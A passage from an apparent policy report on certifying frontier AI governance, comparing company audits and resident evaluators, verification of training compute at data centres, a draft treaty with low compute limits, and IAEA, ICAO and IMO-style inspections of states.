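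Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected the second level to become practical by mid-2026. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

They intend the top level for states that distrust each other. Their example is checking that the United States and China are meeting shared baseline standards for AI safety and security, though they think domestic regulators might eventually need this level too. Governments would probably have to be involved, and the auditors might need security clearances and representatives from several countries. A party that expected the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat would not rely on the third level when the stakes were very high.

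Some of the fourth-level methods would work less well in X than in a country with independent courts. An unannounced inspection surprises A only if X admits the inspectors without warning anyone. A cash reward for exposing hidden chips gives little incentive to an engineer who could go to prison for espionage after claiming it. So the audit of A depends on X's good behaviour, which is one of the things Y wanted to check.

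Their rule that auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do, would suit an international body well. The body could refuse A the certificate even though it could not force A to open a locked room. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since $5 million a year is 0.5 per cent of the spending level that Ball and Ramakrishnan use as a trigger.

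### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

Companies can already get a certificate for how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to have an AI policy, named people responsible for it, assessments of risk and of effects on the public, internal audits, reviews by senior managers and a procedure for correcting faults. It is the same type of standard as ISO 14001, which covers environmental management. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate.

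The standard is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so a hospital with a scheduling tool could hold the same certificate as A. Each organisation also decides how much risk it will accept. An ISO auditor would check that A had assessed whether M could help someone make a pathogen, recorded its decision and acted on it. The auditor wouldn't have to test M, and A could keep the certificate after accepting a risk that Y would find unacceptable. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by contrast, has auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities even at its lowest level.

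The main advantage of ISO/IEC 42001 is that it is already in place. The United States and China both belong to ISO, and certifying bodies in many countries know how to audit a management system. An international body could accept the certificate as evidence that a developer keeps proper records, then add requirements on dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the internal use of models.

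### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to admitting resident evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that they have the same kind of access as employees, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. The precedent was banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside staff. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made resident evaluators one of five principles for a federal law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and slower development at the frontier.

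Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that these proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Other companies have accepted a weaker, voluntary arrangement. At the end of September, six AI firms signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

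Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most developed so far. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove sensitive details.

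METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who trust METR completely might want to see it.

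*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison with bank supervisors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under an accountant's standard of independence, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. The last point is the most serious for a certificate, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. A certifying body could address part of the problem by cancelling a developer's certificate as soon as the developer withdrew the examiners' access.

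Funding evaluators is another difficulty. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what resident evaluators should see or how they should report it. Yet Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need, among other things, financial independence from the company. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at the third level. Anthropic's proposal for US law includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one.

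The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether a private industry of assessors is necessary. It suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since the United States has only about five frontier laboratories. An international body could also manage with a small staff. Placing six resident examiners at each of ten developers would require 60 people, plus specialists who could travel between them, and even three times as many would be a small organisation. But the examiners could not be X's officials if Y were to rely on their reports.

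### Good paperwork, moving rules and shared secrets

An audit of a developer's records can miss a weak test. Developer A's staff might test model M, record the results, hold the required meeting and approve the release, all in the right order. The auditors would find no fault in the records even if the tests were too easy to show what M could do. Repeating A's tests would give the same reassuring results, so the audit also has to include independent tests of M.

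Developers also write their own frameworks and change them. When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. The February 2026 version dropped that unilateral promise but added regular public reports on risk.

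Some revision is healthy, since no one writing a framework in 2023 could have foreseen the models of 2026. But if A's certificate states only that A follows its framework, A can keep the certificate by relaxing the framework. OpenAI's clause about competitors would be especially awkward between rival states, because A could lower its requirements in response to a developer in Y, the developer in Y could then do the same, and both would still be following their own rules. The certificate should name the version of the framework that the evaluators examined, and the certifying body should set minimum requirements that A cannot change.

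Protecting secrets is harder in a company audit than in a model test, which can take place in a closed room with one set of weights. The evaluators must learn about all of A's projects, including how it trains its models, how it divides up its chips and which ideas it has tried and abandoned. A list of failed experiments could save a competitor months of work, and an evaluator who moves on to a developer in Y will still remember it. Export controls may also forbid A from showing some of the material to foreign nationals.

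Brundage and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries. Auditors could work at the developer's offices on monitored computers. They could also form a "clean team", as companies do before a merger, whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Software that hides the test from the developer and the model from the tester has worked in trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

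The auditors could also split the work, with one group seeing the training methods and another the security arrangements. This would limit what any one person could leak, but problems that arise between departments would be harder to notice, and those are a large part of the reason for auditing the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan's first example of risky conduct is a developer that lets a foreign adversary steal an algorithmic secret, and X would see a resident team that included citizens of Y as an obvious way for that to happen.

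## Certifying training facilities

A facility certificate would cover a building and the work done inside it. For example, it might state that a site held 100,000 chips of a named type on 1 March, that one developer and one government agency were its only users over the next three months, and that nobody carried out a training run there above 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors could count the chips without learning how the developer trains its models, so the certificate puts fewer secrets at risk than a company audit.

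The last of these findings is by far the hardest to support, because a chip looks the same from the outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. By contrast, a few people with a list of serial numbers can count the chips, and the operator's contracts show who paid to use them.

A limit on training has one advantage over any test of a finished model: it applies before the model exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would rather restrict training according to what the resulting model could do. Since nobody can reliably predict this, they restrict the amount of computation instead.

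### How long a training run takes

Inspectors can estimate how long a site would need for a training run from four numbers:

days = training compute / (chips × operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it achieves in real work, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The table assumes 40% utilisation and a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about that of NVIDIA's H100 chip. Newer chips are faster, so a site would need fewer of them.

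| Training run | 1,000 chips | Site S (100,000 chips) | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7 hours | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 7 hours | 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 3 days | 800 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 29 days | 8,000 |

The last column shows roughly which sites the certifying body would have to cover. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, it can probably ignore an isolated site with 1,000 chips, because the chips would be obsolete before they finished a forbidden run. A limit of 10²⁴ would require it to cover even sites with 80 chips, which fit in ten ordinary servers. Baker and colleagues restrict their work on verification to uses of thousands of chips for several months. Since 5,000 chips perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, methods designed for that scale would suit a limit of 10²⁵ or more.

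Very large sites pose a different problem, because a forbidden run would use only a small share of their capacity. S can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, so a run of 10²⁶ would use only 8% of that. If A reported that its chips ran at 40% utilisation all year and the true figure was 43.2%, the difference would be enough for the whole run. Inspectors at S therefore need quite precise measurements. If the limit were 10²⁴, they would have to detect a run that used less than a thousandth of the site's annual capacity.

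### Declaring and counting the chips

Country X would begin by declaring the address of S, the number and type of chips, their serial numbers and how they connect to one another. The inspectors could then check a random sample of the chips rather than all 100,000. If 1,000 were missing, a sample of 300 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 100 were missing, the sample would have to be about 3,000 for the same chance.

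Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. The cameras would mainly serve to show that declared chips stay where they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 methods of controlling AI hardware by how ready they are and also classes physical inspection as usable now. The weakness of physical inspection is that it takes a lot of labour.

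To find chips that X never declared, the certifying body would need a register that tracks every chip from the factory, so it could compare the number made with the number found. Ansari thinks this needs engineering work but no fundamental research. It is feasible because so few companies make the chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC alone manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. But a new register wouldn't include chips already sold, so somebody would have to look for those.

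The body could also check a chip's location from a distance by timing its reply to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. It would help show that a chip was still in X, but not what it was doing.

### Checking what the chips do

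Electricity meters are the obvious place to start, since a site that draws almost no power can't be training a frontier model. Operators already have meters, which Ansari considers good enough for coarse monitoring. However, power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

The pattern of power use may be more informative. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations, so the power a data centre draws can rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how an inspector might look for that rhythm in the supply to a whole site. In the model, training produces the rhythm but ordinary use of a finished AI model does not. However, power equipment at the site can remove the signal by suppressing a narrow band of frequencies around the rhythm, which leaves the rest of the record looking normal.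 An operator who knew what the inspectors were looking for would have good reason to install such equipment.

Sensors could instead measure the current flowing into each chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements from an NVIDIA H200. Using the method at S would require installing sensors on 100,000 chips and stopping A from tampering with them.

Ansari reports that software that classifies workloads automatically has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres that cooperated. Nobody had systematically tested it against an operator who disguised the work. Even with an honest operator, 95% accuracy would mean 500 mistakes in every 10,000 jobs, and somebody would have to investigate them.

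Another approach is to record the data that passes between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would tap a cluster's network cables and keep evidence of the traffic for later checks. The device would supply raw evidence of what the chips did, but other methods would have to establish whether the work was allowed.

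The most convincing check would be to repeat some of the training. A would save copies of M's weights at intervals and record which data it used in between. The inspectors would choose one of these copies, run the recorded data and check whether the result matched the next copy. If the declared work was genuine and accounted for all the electricity that S had used, there would be little room for a secret run. The method still needs research, and it brings back the problem of secrecy, because the inspectors would need M's weights and training data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests doing such sensitive computation in neutral data centres that the two sides would build and guard together.

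Chips could eventually count their own operations. The H100 already has counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's internal software. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts' views on built-in verification for use between states ranged from achievable in two years at a cost of tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

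Baker and colleagues recommend combining several independent methods. Three of their six "layers" are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could detect violations by itself if fully developed. In July 2025 they expected that a determined state could get round the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. The human layers need less preparation, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

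In the meantime, inspectors could use cruder methods. Training usually requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require slow cables and check that they are in place. But Ansari cites research that has cut the connection speed needed for large-scale training by about a hundredfold. Inspectors could also require A to switch off any chips whose work they cannot check. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than confirming what it is computing, but this would cost A a great deal of money.

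### A draft agreement with very low limits

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025. It is meant to stop progress towards AI smarter than people at every mental task, possibly for decades. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about three times as much. The agreement would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model. S could perform that much computation in 42 minutes.

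Anyone could do a training run below 10²² FLOP without permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the run used only techniques on an approved list, and both would have to approve it in writing.

The rules on chips would be just as strict. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Chips would count as one cluster if they shared a building, were connected by fast links or were used together on the same job. Each state would have 120 days to find and register its clusters. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Even broken chips would stay on the register until the new international body had certified their destruction.

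Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate that this many chips would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming 50% utilisation and a number format that roughly doubles the chips' speed. Under the assumptions in the table above, the same chips would need 18 days and five years respectively.

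At declared sites, the agreement allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. If these methods could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off. States could negotiate less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. This might persuade a defence ministry to take part, but inspectors would then have the least access to the facilities that worry other states most.

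Under this agreement, S could run existing models but not train anything near the frontier. Inspectors would mainly have to distinguish running a model from training one, which is easier than measuring the size of a training run. They couldn't certify S as a place where A safely trained M, because training M there would violate the agreement.

The draft would have X concentrate chips in known places, partly so that other countries could watch them more easily and, in a crisis, strike them. X's generals would probably see the register as a list of targets. In a version presented at a conference in 2026, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and might leak sensitive information. They accept that there is no political will for it yet.

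### What counts towards the limit

Two honest inspectors could disagree about whether A had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, because there is a dispute over how to count compute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, including abandoned versions and any larger "teacher" model whose answers the developer uses to train a smaller one. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has recommended leaving out abandoned branches and repeated calculations. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers hide much of their work.

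The choice between a narrow and a broad count can determine whether A has complied with the agreement. Suppose A uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations on a teacher model, 3 × 10²⁵ on versions of M that it abandons, and 2 × 10²⁵ on the final version. M is far below the limit if only the final version counts, but a broad count includes all three and comes to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the limit.

Casper and colleagues would exempt models that other people have made freely available, and work that only reduces risks to society. The second exemption is meant to avoid discouraging safety research. It would be hard to apply between rivals, because inspectors would have to decide whether a round of training had made a model safer or just more capable.

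Chips can perform more operations per second if they store each number less precisely, and a developer might claim that these lower-precision operations should count for less in the total. MIRI's draft prevents this by calculating the total both as operations actually performed and as the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, and using the higher figure.

Inspecting a facility avoids some of these arguments, because the chips perform the same operations whether A describes the work as a failed experiment or as safety research. A site with only 5,000 chips will perform fewer than 10²⁶ operations in a year at normal utilisation, so no single run there can have exceeded the limit, however the operations are counted. S has more than 12 times that capacity, so inspectors there would still have to decide which operations belonged to which model.

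### How nuclear inspectors work

The usual model for inspecting facilities is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure the material at declared sites and compare their measurements with the operator's records. They also take samples that might reveal undeclared work, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

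A fairly small staff can inspect a large number of sites. The IAEA says its work in 2024 covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. NEI Magazine reports that inspectors spent just over 14,000 days at such places in 2023, or about 11 inspector-days per site. If each inspector could spend 100 days a year in the field, 140 inspectors could do the work, not counting the analysts and technicians who support them.

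The IAEA checks nuclear material more often when a state could turn it into a bomb more quickly. In a 2025 letter to Iran, the agency said its goal was to detect within one month the diversion of a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, which is enough that a state might be able to make a weapon. A month would be too long at S, which can complete a 10²⁶ run in 29 days. By the time inspectors arrived, the chips might be back at their usual work and the new model somewhere else.

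Chips differ from uranium in a more basic way. If X takes uranium from a store, some of it is missing afterwards, but A can use S for a forbidden run and leave every chip in place. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is long after the enrichment took place, but today's chips keep no trustworthy record of what they computed last month. An intact seal on the door would show that nobody had carried the chips out, but A could still send them a new program over the network. Chips are easier to account for, though, because inspectors can count them individually, whereas measurements at a plant that processes nuclear material in bulk always have some error.

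Both kinds of inspection fail when a state stops cooperating. In June 2026 the IAEA had no information on the status of Iran's enriched uranium. Its inspectors had been unable to visit the sites hit in the war, and it said it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to the Associated Press's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). If X shut the inspectors out of S, the certifying body should suspend the certificate within days, because a month would be long enough for a complete training run.

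### What happens outside the building

Even a training run that stayed within the limit might produce a dangerous model, and A could improve that model later without another large run. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most AI laws focus on initial training and so miss later gains such as run-time reasoning. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the computing used for initial training. For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP, that is less than 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 chips could perform in a month.

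Small sites can share a large training run without being close together. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on chips on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. In one project the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which would make the connection between them harder to notice. These models are much smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up. But the trend is one reason Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips will be more reliable than tracking data centres.

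A could also get around certification by renting chips. It could use chips in a third country, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns, and nothing would change at S. It could also divide the work between several rental companies so that none of them saw a large run. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which a developer could in theory have presented as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. To detect such splitting, the companies would have to identify their customers and share information with one another, including across borders.

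Finally, M can run somewhere other than where A trained it. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters fit on an ordinary hard drive, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The certificate for S would remain accurate even if someone copied M to a military data centre that no inspector had visited.

### Why large sites are hard to hide

The main argument for certifying facilities is that frontier training still needs a huge, expensive building. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a site with 100,000 of them would need $3.1 billion worth of chips. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site would need 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use.

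Scher and colleagues consider sites with more than 100,000 H100s hard to hide, and think intelligence services could probably find those with as few as 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These estimates are fairly reassuring if the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, because a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about ten months to reach it, and one with 1,000 would need eight years. But if the limit is 10²⁴, the 1,000-chip site would need only a month. On past trends, the certifying body would also have to cut its limit by about two-thirds each year to keep pace with better algorithms.

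The argument also depends on there being few chip manufacturers. A register that begins at TSMC's factories is useful only while X has to buy its chips there. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and Ansari warns that chip production may spread before the most secure verification methods are ready. Y would then need inspectors in X's chip factories as well as its data centres.

Staffing should be manageable if the body concentrates on the largest sites. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, according to Scher and colleagues. With two inspectors per site, the 14,000 days a year that IAEA inspectors spend in the field would be enough to inspect 19 data centres the size of S year-round, but not every building with 80 chips.

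## Certifying a state's regulatory system

If a certificate covered country X's regulatory system, X's own regulator would examine developer A, model M and site S. International evaluators would read X's laws, check whether the regulator enforces them, and decide whether to certify X. They would need fewer people than a body that inspected every data centre, and they would not need access to M's weights. But Y would learn about M only second-hand.

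Trager and colleagues proposed in August 2023 that a new International AI Organization (IAIO) certify states' regulatory systems. They modelled the IAIO on three bodies that audit governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) are UN agencies for air travel and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering.

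### What the organisation would do

The IAIO would first write standards with national regulators, companies and academics. Some of these standards would apply to data centres and AI companies, because the evaluators need to know what a state's regulator should require of them. Each government could choose its own legal mechanism for meeting the standards.

The evaluators would then check whether X has adopted the standards in law and can reliably enforce them. A law requiring tests does little if nobody has the authority to enter A's offices or the money to hire testers. Trager and colleagues expect the evaluators to look at results too, as the FATF does when it rates countries on 11 "immediate outcomes" as well as on their laws. X would receive the certificate if it complied fully, and keep it as long as it continued to comply.

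It is unclear who should run such a body. Trager and colleagues doubt that it belongs in the UN, because the permanent members of the Security Council have more divergent interests in AI than in aviation. It could instead be an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups. Its board might reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, since those states might otherwise stay out. The IAEA's board does this for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. A small group of states could start the scheme and admit others later.

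### Three licences

As an example of what the standards might require, Trager and colleagues would have each state issue three kinds of licence.

| Licence for | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Anyone training or deploying a model above a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ FLOP | Tell the regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware. Have the risks assessed, by the developer or a third party. Accept the regulator's rules on access and security after release. |
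| A developer | Any company training models above a set amount of compute | Show that its systems are secure, follow guidance on sharing models, and document past compliance. |
| A data centre | Any site or operator above a set size, for example 1,000 data-centre chips | Refuse unlicensed developers and projects, account for all chip purchases, protect models from attack, and report customers who train frontier models. |

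The two example thresholds fit together reasonably well, because a site with 1,000 H100 chips could train a model just large enough to need a licence after about a month of training. The compute threshold looks low now, because most frontier AI laws that states have since passed or debated start at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Trager and colleagues expected to revise it over time.

Because the licences overlap, a developer that wanted to train in secret would also need a data centre operator willing to break the law. The operators' reports would help the regulator notice a developer that split one training run between several sites. Trager and colleagues also want regulators to be able to check that a project ran on the hardware its developer named, though this is still difficult. They would also add liability rules to deter harm.

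A small country might have a large data centre and no AI regulator. The IAIO could monitor companies there at the government's request, although the government would still have to impose any penalties. Sharing one team of monitors would be cheaper than building an agency in every country, and other states might find the results easier to believe. To support this optional service, Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency's inspections to those of a lift company, which are more credible than an inspection by the building's owner. The comparison is also an objection to the rest of their scheme, in which each state's regulator inspects that state's own companies.

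### Trade restrictions as the penalty

The IAIO could not fine X or shut down A, but participating states would refuse to import or sell AI products unless every jurisdiction in the supply chain held an IAIO certificate. If X lost its certificate, A could not sell M in those markets. A carmaker in a third country, Z, could not sell cars there either if their software depended on M. Participating states could also stop exporting AI chips to X.

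Each state would put these restrictions into its own law. Trager and colleagues think international trade law allows them, because the main agreements let governments restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security interests, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily. They also cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

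The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can recognise a banned chip but can't tell whether M helped to write a program. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and point to techniques for marking digital files and tracing their origin. Those techniques work less well when the maker wants to remove the mark.

Z might also prefer not to enforce the ban, since that would hurt its own carmakers. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that Z would lose its own certificate if it kept buying from X. Most agreements rely on states being willing to punish a violator, but under this one they would have to organise to spare it. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, makes the import ban one of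 the standards and leaves export controls optional.

The stricter version would be harder to agree on and could collapse suddenly. If a very large market left the scheme, every remaining member would have to cut it off or give up the rule, and Trager and colleagues concede that a few such exits could set off a cascade of departures. The markets large enough to cause this probably include the countries that produce most frontier models.

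### Keeping foreign evaluators out of the leading firms

Trager and colleagues think secrets would probably leak if an international body scrutinised the most advanced AI companies, because of the access that safety checks are likely to need. They mention a widespread belief that some states used the IAEA to obtain nuclear technology. Under their plan, only a state's own regulator would enter a company's offices, and it would pass on only what the International AI Organization (IAIO) needed to judge the regulator.

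This only partly solves the problem, because the people who write the standards also need to understand the most advanced methods. Suppose A discovers a way to reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute. The licensing threshold should then fall from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, but X could hardly explain why without revealing that the discovery exists.

Some measures could partly solve this problem. A regulator can estimate how efficient a method is from a model's training compute and test scores, without knowing the method itself. X could recommend the lower threshold without giving its reasons, though other states would then be less inclined to adopt it. Or the IAIO could copy the IAEA, where a few staff read intelligence from governments under non-disclosure agreements and the head of the agency sometimes receives it in a private briefing. Trager and colleagues expect states at the frontier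 to withhold some information that would help everyone.

The certificate would exclude AI that a state builds under its own direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. One reason is that arms control is slow and often fails. Another is that companies were doing most of the leading work. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Trager and colleagues also hope that civilian rules would indirectly improve military AI, because armed forces depend on civilian suppliers.

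But because of the exclusion, X could easily remove A's most dangerous project from the certificate's scope by moving it into the defence ministry. The certificate would stay valid, even though Y would probably worry about that project more than about anything A sells.

### How ICAO audits a country

ICAO has audited governments since 1999, so this kind of assessment has a long record. By January 2025 its audits had covered 187 states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic.

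The auditors work from a standard list of questions about the country's oversight of aviation. There were 790 of them in the edition for 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements", which range from basic legislation and qualified staff to licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems. If the state can't produce enough evidence of compliance, the auditors record a finding against it. The score is simple:

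effective implementation (%) = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

Nigeria's 2023 audit ran from 30 August to 11 September. BusinessDay reported that the country scored 70%, up from 67.1% at its previous audit in 2016.

ICAO chooses which countries to audit by risk, based on their earlier results, amount of air traffic and progress on known faults. It has no short fixed cycle, as that gap of seven years suggests. It carried out 36 audits in the three years to 2024, besides narrower reviews and missions to confirm that states had corrected earlier faults. At 12 a year, auditing all 193 members would take about 16 years.

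Many of the specialists are on loan from governments. According to ICAO (2025), China and the United States were both among the eight countries with experts on long-term secondment, so two rivals already help run the same system for auditing states.

ICAO publishes the scores by country. It also issues a warning, called a "significant safety concern", when a state's oversight is too weak to ensure that operators follow ICAO's standards. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* states that a warning does not necessarily mean that a particular airline or airport is unsafe. At the end of 2024, nine warnings remained open in six countries, including Russia.

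ICAO cannot ground aircraft. National authorities impose the penalties, as they would for AI. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, it can stop that country's airlines from flying to the United States. China and the EU have related policies. The FAA decides through its own assessment programme, so even in aviation one of the most important markets does not rely entirely on the international audit. Trager and colleagues would let leading AI states run their own assessments too, but warn that these could make the IAIO's certificate less valuable.

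### Whether better scores mean safer flying

Governments are better at passing aviation laws than at enforcing them. In 2024 the average state scored 78.3% for its primary legislation, 63.1% for surveillance and 57.1% for resolving safety problems. That last figure had risen by only two points in ten years. About 40% of states had no working procedure for escalating penalties, such as fines or suspensions, when an airline failed to fix a known fault in time. An audit that examined only the text of X's AI laws would miss enforcement, which states find hardest.

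ICAO's report gives a global average of 68.67%, and its working paper for the same period gives 67.71%. By either figure, the average country still fails almost a third of the aviation questions after 25 years of audits. The IAIO would certify only states in full compliance, so it would have to issue very few certificates or choose a lower pass mark. A lower mark would leave open which failures Y could accept.

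Among countries that ICAO audited more than once between 2014 and 2024, scores rose 50 times, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell 39 times, by an average of 15.3. ICAO takes the overall gain as a sign that its audits help. That is plausible, but the falls are large enough to suggest that an old result can be badly wrong.

The audits' effect on safety is harder to determine. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, with thousands of times as many passengers, but most of that period came before the audits began. ICAO finds that there have been far fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than earlier accident rates would have produced, but it attributes part of the improvement to technology and other safety measures.

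The most direct evidence is a correlation between countries' audit scores and their accident rates. Flight Safety Foundation described this finding, which comes from a report with audit data to the end of 2010. The correlation suggests that the audit questions measure something connected with safety. It doesn't show that audits prevent crashes, because rich countries can probably afford both a well-staffed regulator and newer aircraft.

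A government could use the time before an audit to make its regulatory system look better than it is. ICAO tells states in June which audits it plans for the following year, so they have at least six months to put their files in order. States can also ask for a delay. They postponed ten of ICAO's safety activities between 2022 and 2024, and asked to postpone about 30% of the audits in a parallel aviation security programme, often at short notice.

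Every question counts equally, so a state's score can make its regulatory system look better than it is. A state that failed 79 of the 790 questions would score 90%, even if all 79 concerned inspection and enforcement. ICAO now calculates separate scores for enforcement and for the questions that matter most to safety, which makes such weaknesses easier to see.

None of this is evidence of cheating. ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* found the procedures well designed and effectively implemented, though ICAO was auditing itself.

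### Shipping and money laundering

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) made audits of its member states compulsory in 2016. IIMS's *IMO concludes first mandatory audit cycle covering 168 Member States* reports that the first cycle covered 168 states, which the IMO puts at 94% of its members. The second cycle will start in July 2027, with continuous monitoring between audits and priorities set by risk, according to Shipping Australia (2026).

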